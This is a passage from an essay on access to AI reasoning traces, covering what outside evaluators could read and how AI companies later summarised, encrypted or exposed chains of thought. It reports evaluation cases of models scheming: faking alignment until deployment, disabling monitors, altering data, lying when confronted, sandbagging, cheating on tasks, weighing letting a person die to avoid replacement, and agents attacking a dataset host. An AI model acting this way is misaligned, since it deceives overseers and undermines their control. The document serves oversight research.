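nostalgebraist's complaint and the argument about reputation are the ones that really concern hiding the text from users. OpenAI could have met eggsyntax's request for a number without showing anyone a single chain of thought. Kokotajlo's ranking doesn't mention users at all, because it depends on whether *anyone* could understand the reasoning.

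Demski's objection also implies that users would gain little from a published chain of thought if the text had stopped meaning what it appears to mean. But publication would have helped people find out whether that was happening.

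## What outside evaluators were allowed to read

OpenAI could have let safety researchers read o1's raw reasoning without showing it to the public. It already let several outside organisations test its models before release, but in 2024 none reported reading the raw text. Access widened from 2025, as the table shows.

| Model or event | Evaluator | Reasoning the evaluator could read |
|---|---|---|
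| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | None reported |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Apollo Research | Probably only replies in which the model reasoned aloud |
| o1, December 2024 | Apollo Research | Short summaries written by o1 |
| o1, December 2024 | METR; US and UK government institutes | None reported |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Reasoning traces |
| o3, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Raw reasoning |
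| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Reasoning traces, of which it analysed 81 |
| Companies' internal models, early 2026 | METR | Raw reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Raw reasoning |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 agent records with raw reasoning |

### METR's two weeks with the first models

METR tested how well the first o1 models could work by themselves. According to the September system card, OpenAI gave METR an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, o1-mini on 28 August, and o1-preview itself on 3 September. The evaluation ended on 9 September, three days before the launch, so METR had less than a week with o1-preview.

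METR ran the models as agents, which take a series of steps with software tools to complete a task. The models struggled with the tools at first, but after METR adapted the software around them, they performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR tested. METR thought only a small share of the remaining failures reflected basic limits of o1-preview, and it could not confidently say how capable the models might become with more work.

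OpenAI did not mention giving outside evaluators access to the models' reasoning, which would have helped them work out why an agent failed. Suppose an agent gives up after a tool returns an error message. It may have misread the message or used the wrong format, which a small change to the software could fix, or it may not have known how to do the task. Its actions can look the same in both cases, but its reasoning would often show what had gone wrong.

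METR faced the same difficulty with an earlier version of the full o1. It estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, according to OpenAI's December card. It also did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training.

### The text marked "Assistant"

Apollo tested o1-preview for scheming. In its account of the tests, OpenAI wrote that Apollo had studied what reasoning the model provides "in its chain of thought", which seems to mean that Apollo read the hidden text. However, the examples OpenAI printed are labelled "Assistant" and almost certainly came from the model's visible replies.

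The best evidence is Apollo's prompt, which OpenAI included in an appendix. The prompt included the instruction "Always reason out loud about your actions before taking them." A model that followed this instruction would write out its reasoning in the reply, regardless of what it had already written in its hidden chain of thought. In the appendix's examples, the reasoning leads directly to the command the model then ran.

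Apollo's examples also differ in style from the raw reasoning elsewhere in the card, which OpenAI labelled "o1 CoT". In the "Magic" example, the model refers to itself as "the assistant" and breaks off mid-thought, while Apollo's examples are tidy sentences about "my goal". Apollo also limited its conclusion to simple scheming that "tends to be legible in the model outputs". OpenAI never said outright which text Apollo had read, but "chain of thought" here probably had its older meaning of reasoning that a model writes out in its reply.

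In one example, the model played a city-planning system whose goal was economic growth. It learned that the managers would deploy it only if it favoured sustainability during testing. It wrote that it would choose the sustainable plan for now and pursue its own goal once deployed. In another, the model was supposed to flag fraudulent transactions, but only if the estimated probability of fraud was at least 95%. It wanted to flag as many as possible, so it edited a file to raise one estimate from 86% to 96%. (In the main text of the card, OpenAI illustrated this kind of manipulation with a quotation from a different example.)

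These passages show that o1-preview could form such plans and act on them, but they are less useful for estimating how often it did so. If o1-preview considered a plan in its hidden reasoning and then wrote an innocent reply, Apollo would not have known. The visible reasoning could also exaggerate the problem, because the prompt told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and the model may have been playing a role.

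### Two false answers that look the same

In its own deception trial, OpenAI used the hidden reasoning to separate 389 intentional hallucinations from 183 unintentional ones. An evaluator with only the answers would have had no reliable way to tell which of the 572 false answers were intentional.

Two people could ask o1-preview for brownie recipes and get identical replies, each with a link to a page that does not exist. In its reasoning for the first reply, the model might have written that it could not look up links and would make up a plausible one, and for the second, that it remembered the page. Someone who saw only the replies could not tell that the model had knowingly misled the first user and made an honest mistake with the second.

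The difference affects what a developer should do next. A model that makes honest mistakes about links needs a way to look them up. Being able to look up links might also stop the other model from inventing them, but that model would still tend to pass off guesses as facts, and could do so wherever it cannot check something.

An evaluator who reads only the answer has to guess whether the model is being deceptive. Reading the chain of thought can expose some deception, but an evaluator can still miss some because a model may leave its plan out of it.

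### Asking o1 to explain itself

Apollo tested the full o1 in the autumn of 2024, and this time OpenAI stated that Apollo had no access to the hidden chain of thought. Instead, Apollo prompted the model to briefly summarize its reasoning.

In most of these tests, Apollo gave o1 a computer task and told it to pursue a particular goal strongly. During the task, o1 found clear evidence that its developers or users wanted something else. It tried to switch off what it believed was a monitoring system in 5% of the relevant runs and secretly altered data to serve its own goal in 19%. When Apollo gave it a goal without telling it to pursue the goal strongly, these figures fell to about 1% and 6%.

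Apollo could identify many of these actions from the commands alone, since a command that disables a monitor is fairly clear. It needed the reasoning to establish why o1 had acted, because an altered figure in a file, for example, could be sabotage or carelessness.

A summary from the model under test is weak evidence on that question. When Apollo confronted o1 about its actions in follow-up interviews, o1 denied them or invented explanations 99% of the time. o1-preview never deceived Apollo on follow-up in the monitoring tests, but it did in 71% of the data-manipulation cases. An admission in one of o1's summaries is still informative, because o1 had little reason to invent a scheme, but Apollo could not conclude much from a summary that mentioned none.

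### The government institutes

The American and British governments' AI safety institutes also tested a version of o1 before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) measured its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development during what they called a limited period of access. OpenAI gave them a version that did not have all the safeguards planned for the public release, which helps testers find out what a model can do.

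According to the institutes' joint report, their software sent the model a prompt, turned its output into a command, ran the command, and added the result to the next prompt. This method has no step for collecting hidden reasoning. Experts from the US institute, the National Security Agency and the American government's cybersecurity agency read transcripts of the hacking tests, but transcripts assembled this way would contain only o1's replies, its commands and their results.

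On 40 hacking challenges from public competitions, o1 solved 45% in at least one of ten attempts. The best other model solved 35%. The institutes had to work around o1's problems with tools and output format, and said a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

In "my first pwnie", one of the British institute's easier challenges, o1 failed all ten attempts, while two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each succeeded in 10% of theirs. Luck is the most likely explanation for such a small difference. But o1 might also have found the solution and then formatted its command badly or, less plausibly, failed on purpose. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, and each would have different implications for o1's capability, which the institutes were trying to measure.

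### The first traces METR could read

By August 2025, OpenAI was letting METR review GPT-5's reasoning before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to read it. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming to appear less capable. METR also found many cases in the reasoning where GPT-5 had cheated on its tasks, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Both findings affect whether test scores can be trusted.

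OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what had been removed, including some longer extracts from GPT-5's reasoning. He said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone, but readers still could not check all the evidence METR had seen.

OpenAI provided reasoning traces again that November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR received an early version on 4 November, got access to its reasoning the next day, and sent OpenAI draft findings on 14 November. In between, OpenAI supplied a second version and then warned that a bug might have affected METR's results.

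OpenAI could retain the data METR sent to the version with visible reasoning. This is a drawback for evaluators who want to keep their tests private. It may help explain why METR analysed only 81 transcripts, though METR did not give this as the reason. Thirty came from scenarios that tempt a model to do serious harm, 20 from tests of whether it could plan to subvert its developers, and 31 from AI research tasks. METR hoped to read the reasoning from all its main tests in future.

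A monitor based on GPT-5 read the subversion and research transcripts and flagged seven for sandbagging. METR checked them by hand and found that all seven were false alarms. In earlier tests, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed a real one.

The traces were also useful to METR when the model behaved well. In one scenario, the model was told to serve American interests and learned that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it with a system that did not share this goal. Kyle was trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the model could cancel the emergency services. It did not cancel them in any of ten runs. In one run, its reasoning showed that it had considered letting him die before deciding against it, which METR could not have learned from the model's actions.

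METR could read the model's reasoning, but its confidence in that reasoning depended partly on OpenAI's statement that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR said it had not independently verified this or OpenAI's other assurances.

### Reading o3

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published passages of o3's raw reasoning from their joint study of scheming. Nine months earlier, Apollo had been limited to o1's own summaries of its reasoning, but now it could read the raw text. In one case, o3 found a document suggesting that it might not be deployed if it did too well on a set of chemistry questions, and it reasoned that it should get some of them wrong on purpose. An evaluator who saw only its answers would have concluded that o3 was poor at chemistry.

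The sandbagging passage was useful because it contained a plain statement of o3's plan. Readers cannot be sure what o3 was doing in other passages, which contained the misplaced words, such as "overshadow", and the repetitive loops that researchers argued about in 2026. The odd words may have been meaningless habits left over from training or had a function that nobody has identified.

METR found milder examples in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. While deciding whether to reuse some existing programs, the model wrote that "some may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions". (Crates are packages of code in the Rust programming language.) METR interpreted "code illusions" as part of the model's worry that a solution might not be valid, which fits the context. In the scenario with Kyle, the model's dilemma is clear despite the broken grammar: "But immediate human safety priority? Serve American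 interests: rescue?"

METR found limited signs that this model used such language less often than GPT-5 had, but it had too few transcripts to draw a confident conclusion. The examples show that a person can follow oddly worded reasoning, at least when that person can compare it with the task and the model's actions. An evaluator with only a short extract would find this much harder.

### What OpenAI could keep out of METR's reports

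METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said it had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

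Evaluators got better terms early the following year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could begin operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation very hard to stop.

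None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, but they could remove non-public information from it. METR noted the removals only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without anyone outside knowing. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced some of its decisions, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A reader commented that an evaluator needs this relationship more than the company needs the evaluator.

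The next evaluation went back to the earlier terms. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and had access to its raw chain of thought, but OpenAI had to approve the report. METR also received a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards, and information about incidents inside OpenAI.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The cheating made its ability very difficult to measure. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

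METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. This holds only if the worse tendencies would be equally visible. METR acknowledged this and said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought outsiders could not settle the question with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning.

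### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident came closer to that kind of access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, mostly fragments of files, and about 1,300 records of agents' runs that included the raw reasoning. They had time to read only a small part of this and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July.

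According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. Network logs could have established much of what the agents did, but their reasoning was most helpful for finding out why they did it. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, though an attack on a site that hosts datasets might look like an attempt to steal the test's answers.

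The records also showed that the agents did not all behave alike. The discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the online forum LessWrong quotes an agent that refused to take part. It had worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and it called this "malicious". Without the reasoning, readers might have been unable to tell this agent from one that had simply failed to join in.

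Even with the raw text, the investigators could not treat every transcript as a genuine record of what an agent had done. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it negotiated with the investigators over how they would describe the removals. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A LessWrong commenter criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and suggested requiring it by law after sufficiently serious incidents.

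Testing before release would also not have covered models that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one such research model. METR had examined OpenAI's internal models earlier in the year, but that assessment ended in mid-March, almost two months before the agents' first known message-board post.

### Duties under the European code

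Most of this access was voluntary. The closest thing to a general duty to grant it is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has signed.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. It commits companies to giving independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to its chains of thought, if these are available. Companies must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed are exempt.

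Under such a commitment, it would be hard to justify giving Apollo only the summaries that o1 wrote about itself. But the code does not require companies to show the reasoning to customers. It also calls for "adequate" access without specifying how much, so a company and an evaluator could still disagree about whether six days was enough.

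## Alternatives tried later: full traces, fuller summaries and restricted access

The European code lets companies decide what their customers can read, and companies have tried most of the options since o1. OpenAI wrote fuller summaries. Anthropic and Google let customers read the complete reasoning for a while, then stopped. OpenAI also released open models whose raw reasoning anyone can read. If OpenAI had to hide o1's reasoning in 2024, the companies that showed their models' reasoning should have run into trouble.

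### A longer summary for o3-mini

Early in 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, a faster and cheaper reasoning model, and at first showed users only a brief overview of its reasoning. But customers could read the reasoning tokens of some competing models, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. These were DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and a preview of QwQ.

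Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suspected that one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention was that it showed its reasoning. In a footnote that Willison (2025) reproduced, he called this "a user interface choice" unrelated to the model itself. If so, OpenAI could show o1's reasoning without retraining the model.

In early February, OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning, but not the raw text. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* that both free and paying users got the more detailed display. According to OpenAI's explanation in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the model first reasons freely, and a further step then reviews the raw text, removes unsafe content, simplifies complex ideas and, where necessary, translates the result into the user's language.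 OpenAI said that "the model" does the reviewing, so o3-mini may have edited its own text, though a separate summarizer could have done so instead.

The translation helped people who don't read English. But if the display is always in the user's own language, nobody outside OpenAI can see when the model reasons in a different one. Users had noticed o1 "thinking" in Chinese only a month earlier.

TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) noted that the earlier overview made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts. The new display gave them more detail, and TechRadar's writer, who had criticized the old one, much preferred it. Others complained on X that it was still a summary and asked for the full text.

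OpenAI told TechRadar and eWeek that it kept the raw text hidden because it was hard to understand. That is a good reason to offer a tidier version, but a poor one for withholding the original from people who ask for it. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, gave a better reason on Reddit, which Jackson quoted in the eWeek article. Weil said that showing everything "leads to competitive distillation", but that power users wanted it and OpenAI would look for a balance. He evidently didn't think the raw text would be too hard for power users.

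### Summaries and encrypted reasoning for developers

The February change did not give developers summaries through the API. OpenAI added those on 21 May 2025, eight months after o1's launch. *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) said the summaries would be like those in ChatGPT, come at no extra cost, and make it easier for developers to debug and audit their software. They provided, in condensed form, roughly what Willison had found lacking on the first day.

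In an example from OpenAI's current guide, a user asks for the capital of France. In the summary, the model calls the question straightforward and considers hinting at the city's charm by mentioning its history, art and culture. The answer is "The capital of France is Paris." A developer can see from the summary, but not from the answer, that the model considered and dropped this idea. The summary does not show whether the raw reasoning contained anything else.

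The summaries were also unreliable at first. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI staff confirmed that o3 sometimes returned no summary, particularly when the request gave the model tools. Developers auditing a model need a record of every request, especially when the model can use tools. Staff also told developers that only organizations verified by OpenAI could receive summaries.

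In the same May announcement, OpenAI introduced encrypted reasoning, which solves a different problem. Developers had complained in 2024 that o1 forgot its working between turns. OpenAI could keep the reasoning on its own servers and reuse it, but some customers do not allow the company to retain their data. With encryption, the process works like this:

1. The model reasons and answers, and OpenAI returns the answer together with an encrypted copy of the reasoning.
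2. The customer's software stores that copy but cannot read it.
3. With the next request, the software sends the copy back.
4. OpenAI decrypts it and gives it to the model, which continues from its earlier work.

OpenAI said that o3 and o4-mini were more capable and used fewer tokens when they reused reasoning between tool calls. Customers learned nothing more from this about how the models reached their answers.

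According to OpenAI's guide, the later GPT-5.6 models can by default access their reasoning from previous turns if the customer's software supplies the history. If o1-preview had worked this way, it would have had access to its earlier doubts about "Magic" when a user asked how confident it had been. Judging by OpenAI's monitorability tests, it might still not have disclosed them.

The guide also lists restrictions that OpenAI describes as safeguards against distillation. The API removes old reasoning if a customer switches to another model family, moves to a less capable model, or takes the conversation to another organization. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes the reasoning if the end user's identifier changes or if someone has edited the conversation that came before the reasoning. OpenAI has to decrypt the reasoning for a model to use it, and it probably worries that a weaker model,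 or one with new instructions, would repeat the text in its answer. The restrictions also affect honest developers, because a developer who corrects an old tool result loses the reasoning that followed it.

### Anthropic shows everything, then a summary

Anthropic had hidden some of Claude's reasoning before o1 appeared, but in February 2025 it decided to show the raw reasoning of its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) gives three reasons: users could understand and check answers more easily, researchers had used contradictions between a model's thinking and its statements to look for deception, and people found the reasoning fascinating.

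Anthropic said it did not know whether Claude's visible reasoning represented what was going on in the model. Its research so far suggested that models very often act on factors they do not mention. A later Anthropic experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models supported this. Researchers gave the models hints about the answers to questions, and the models often used the hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. Customers who could read all of Claude's reasoning therefore still could not be sure why it had given an answer.

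Anthropic also thought that attackers might study the reasoning to build better jailbreaks. More speculatively, it suggested that a model which learned in training that its thoughts would be displayed might hide some of them. A few weeks later, OpenAI's researchers described a different danger, in which the company penalizes thoughts that readers dislike. Anthropic's concern could arise without penalties for particular passages. Anthropic expected its concerns to become more serious as its models became more capable, and it called the display a research preview.

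Anthropic did not apply its usual character training to Claude's reasoning, because it wanted Claude to have as much freedom as possible to think its way to an answer. It warned users that the reasoning would seem more detached than Claude's normal replies and would include wrong and half-baked ideas. This bears directly on OpenAI's 2024 argument, because it suggests that a company could show customers a model's reasoning without first training it to sound pleasant.

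In rare cases, when Claude's reasoning touched on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks or child safety and the potential for harm was high, Anthropic also encrypted the relevant part. The user saw a message saying that the rest of the thought process was not available. On the day of o1's launch, eggsyntax had proposed something similar. This approach let Claude consider harmful material on the way to a harmless answer, while keeping nearly all of its ordinary reasoning visible.

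The full display lasted for one generation of models. By June 2025, Anthropic's developer documentation, *Extended thinking*, described an API that returned a summary of Claude 4's reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), written for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. In the Claude app, a smaller model at first condensed only the longest thought processes, about 5% of the total, and most people could still read the rest in full.

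Anthropic's documentation said that summaries kept the benefits of extended thinking "while preventing misuse". Misuse could mean copying, jailbreaking (which Anthropic had worried about in February), or both. In June 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, were still guessing at the reason for the summaries. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output* wondered whether Anthropic wanted to prevent distillation or avoid responsibility for unvetted text. People had offered the same two explanations for OpenAI's decision in 2024.

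### Google and the "massive regression"

When Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw thoughts with summaries in 2025, developers were more annoyed because many had come to depend on the raw text. They had been able to read it in AI Studio, a website where they test prompts before building them into software. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* called this access one of the model's key advantages over o1 and o3.

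Developers protested in a thread on Google's forum titled *Massive Regression*. One had used the traces to find flawed assumptions and improve prompts. Another needed to confirm that Gemini was following custom instructions rigorously and said this was impossible without the raw text. A third pointed out that customers could no longer check the number of tokens they were paying for. Developers using o1 had faced these difficulties from the beginning, but Gemini's users had worked both with and without the raw text and could compare the two.

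Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on Google's AI Studio and the Gemini API, told developers who had lost access to the raw thoughts that "the value is clear" and that some uses required them, TechIssuesToday reported. He presented the summaries as a way to let API developers see what the model was doing at scale. That makes some sense, because Google had already removed raw thoughts from the API while leaving them in AI Studio. API developers gained summaries at about the time that AI Studio users lost the full text. But Google could have added summaries to the API without removing raw thoughts from AI Studio.

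In another reply in *Massive Regression*, Google promised developers early notice of future changes and said it would improve the summaries and look for ways to expose more. It could imagine raw thoughts eventually becoming a "critical requirement" for all AI systems, because models were doing more of their work, including using tools, while they reasoned. In the meantime, it offered "thought signatures", encrypted reasoning that developers could pass back but not read.

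By the middle of 2025, OpenAI was showing more of its models' reasoning than before, its two rivals were showing less, and all three gave developers similar access to it.

### OpenAI's open models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. Anyone who runs them can read their raw reasoning, because the text is generated on that user's own machine. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that this access is meant for analysis and safety research. Developers also need it because the models can call tools in the middle of their reasoning and need the earlier text to continue. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* therefore tells firms hosting the models to return the raw text to developers.

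But OpenAI advised developers not to show the raw chain of thought to their own users, partly because it might contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions. It recommended showing a summary instead, written by a model that also blocks harmful content, as in ChatGPT.

The second reason is strong, and it was missing from the 2024 launch post. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to offer a 10% discount only to customers who threaten to leave. The chatbot may recite the rule in its reasoning before deciding that a customer does not qualify, and a customer who read that would know to threaten to leave. This justifies hiding the reasoning from the shop's customers, but not from the shop, which wrote the rule.

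Developers using gpt-oss can read all of the model's reasoning and decide how much to pass on. Cerebras, which hosts open models, lets them choose whether to receive the reasoning raw, separated from the answer, or not at all, according to its documentation. OpenAI could have given developers using o1 the same access, but it chose not to extend the arrangement to its hosted models "for the time being".

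OpenAI can fairly reply that gpt-oss is less capable than its best hosted models, so its reasoning contains less that could help a criminal or a competitor. Even so, the release is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people outside the company should not see an unaligned chain of thought, because OpenAI made such text available to anyone and relied on advice to keep it from the public.

The software developer Armin Ronacher wrote in August 2026 that he regretted that companies usually hide the reasoning and was glad that open models reveal it. But he had found that open models' traces could be long and confusing, and thought this was probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. His experience gives some support to OpenAI's user-experience argument, at least for what is shown by default.

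### What companies show in late 2026

According to OpenAI's November 2026 guide for GPT-6.2 Astra, the API still does not expose raw reasoning. Developers have to request summaries and may have to verify their organization first.

Anthropic now shows less by default than it did when it introduced summaries. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Mythos Preview returns no thinking text unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic has kept this default for Claude 5 and later models. For some accounts, it also rejects requests if the conversation before an encrypted block of reasoning has changed, unless the developer drops the block. OpenAI has a similar rule for GPT-6.2.

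Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview still offers summaries, although a developer complained in *Missing Gemini thought summaries* that one way of calling the model had suddenly stopped returning them. People who want full traces generally use open models.

The table compares the main arrangements, including the access that OpenAI has given to outside evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who reads the raw text | What a rival could copy | Pressure on the reasoning | What a customer can check |
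|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, with or without encrypted reasoning | The company | Answers and summaries | Some, if users rate answers after reading summaries | The general approach, if the summary is accurate |
| Full text with dangerous passages withheld (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Customers and the company | Nearly all the reasoning | Complaints and bad publicity | Each visible step, but not whether it is faithful |
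| Full text only in a testing tool (Gemini in AI Studio) | Developers using the tool | Whatever they collect from it | The same, from fewer readers | Prompts under test, but not live requests |
| Open weights (gpt-oss) | Anyone who runs the model | All the reasoning, and the model | Bad publicity, though developers can filter the text | Each step and the token count |
| Access for selected evaluators | Evaluators and the company | Little, if evaluators keep it confidential | Little | Only what evaluators publish |

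### Whether the open traces did harm

Weil's worry about distillation was well founded, because competitors and researchers did copy the reasoning traces. The s1 team trained its model on Gemini's reasoning, and others used reasoning from R1 and QwQ. DeepSeek had released R1 for people to build on, but the use of Gemini's reasoning was the kind of copying OpenAI had tried to avoid.

There is much less evidence that the visible reasoning harmed its readers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1's responses contained more unsafe material when they included the reasoning, but a filter removed most of the difference. There seems to be no well-known case of someone doing serious damage with instructions from Claude's or Gemini's visible reasoning. This is weak reassurance, because both displays were short-lived and the models were far less capable than today's. If an attacker had studied Claude's reasoning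 to design a jailbreak, people might never have traced the attack back to it.

OpenAI's fear that publishing the reasoning would lead a company to clean it up was also barely tested. Anthropic resisted the temptation to give Claude's visible reasoning its usual character training, but it did not have to resist for long. It later disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models, for which it had already replaced the full text with summaries in the API.

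The companies gave different reasons for hiding the text. Kilpatrick talked about serving API developers, Anthropic wrote of misuse, and OpenAI told developers using o3 and o4-mini that it exposed reasoning only in summarized form "for safety". The restrictions themselves are more informative. Anthropic already had a way to withhold dangerous passages, yet it also stopped returning the full text of harmless ones. OpenAI's rule about moving reasoning to a weaker model does nothing to protect an ordinary reader from offensive or dangerous text, and the company says the rule is meant to prevent distillation.

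Filtering out dangerous passages would not resolve the concern about jailbreaking, because an attacker could also learn from harmless passages about OpenAI's rules, like those in o1's reasoning about the coded message. That concern might justify hiding reasoning about the rules, but not routine work such as transposing a matrix.

For that sort of work, OpenAI could have restricted access to the raw text instead of refusing it entirely. It already requires organizations to verify themselves before they can read a summary. It could have offered verified organizations the raw text too, with dangerous passages withheld and a contract forbidding its use in training. A dishonest customer might still have copied the text, but OpenAI would have known whom to cut off. The customers Willison spoke for could have used the text to debug their prompts.
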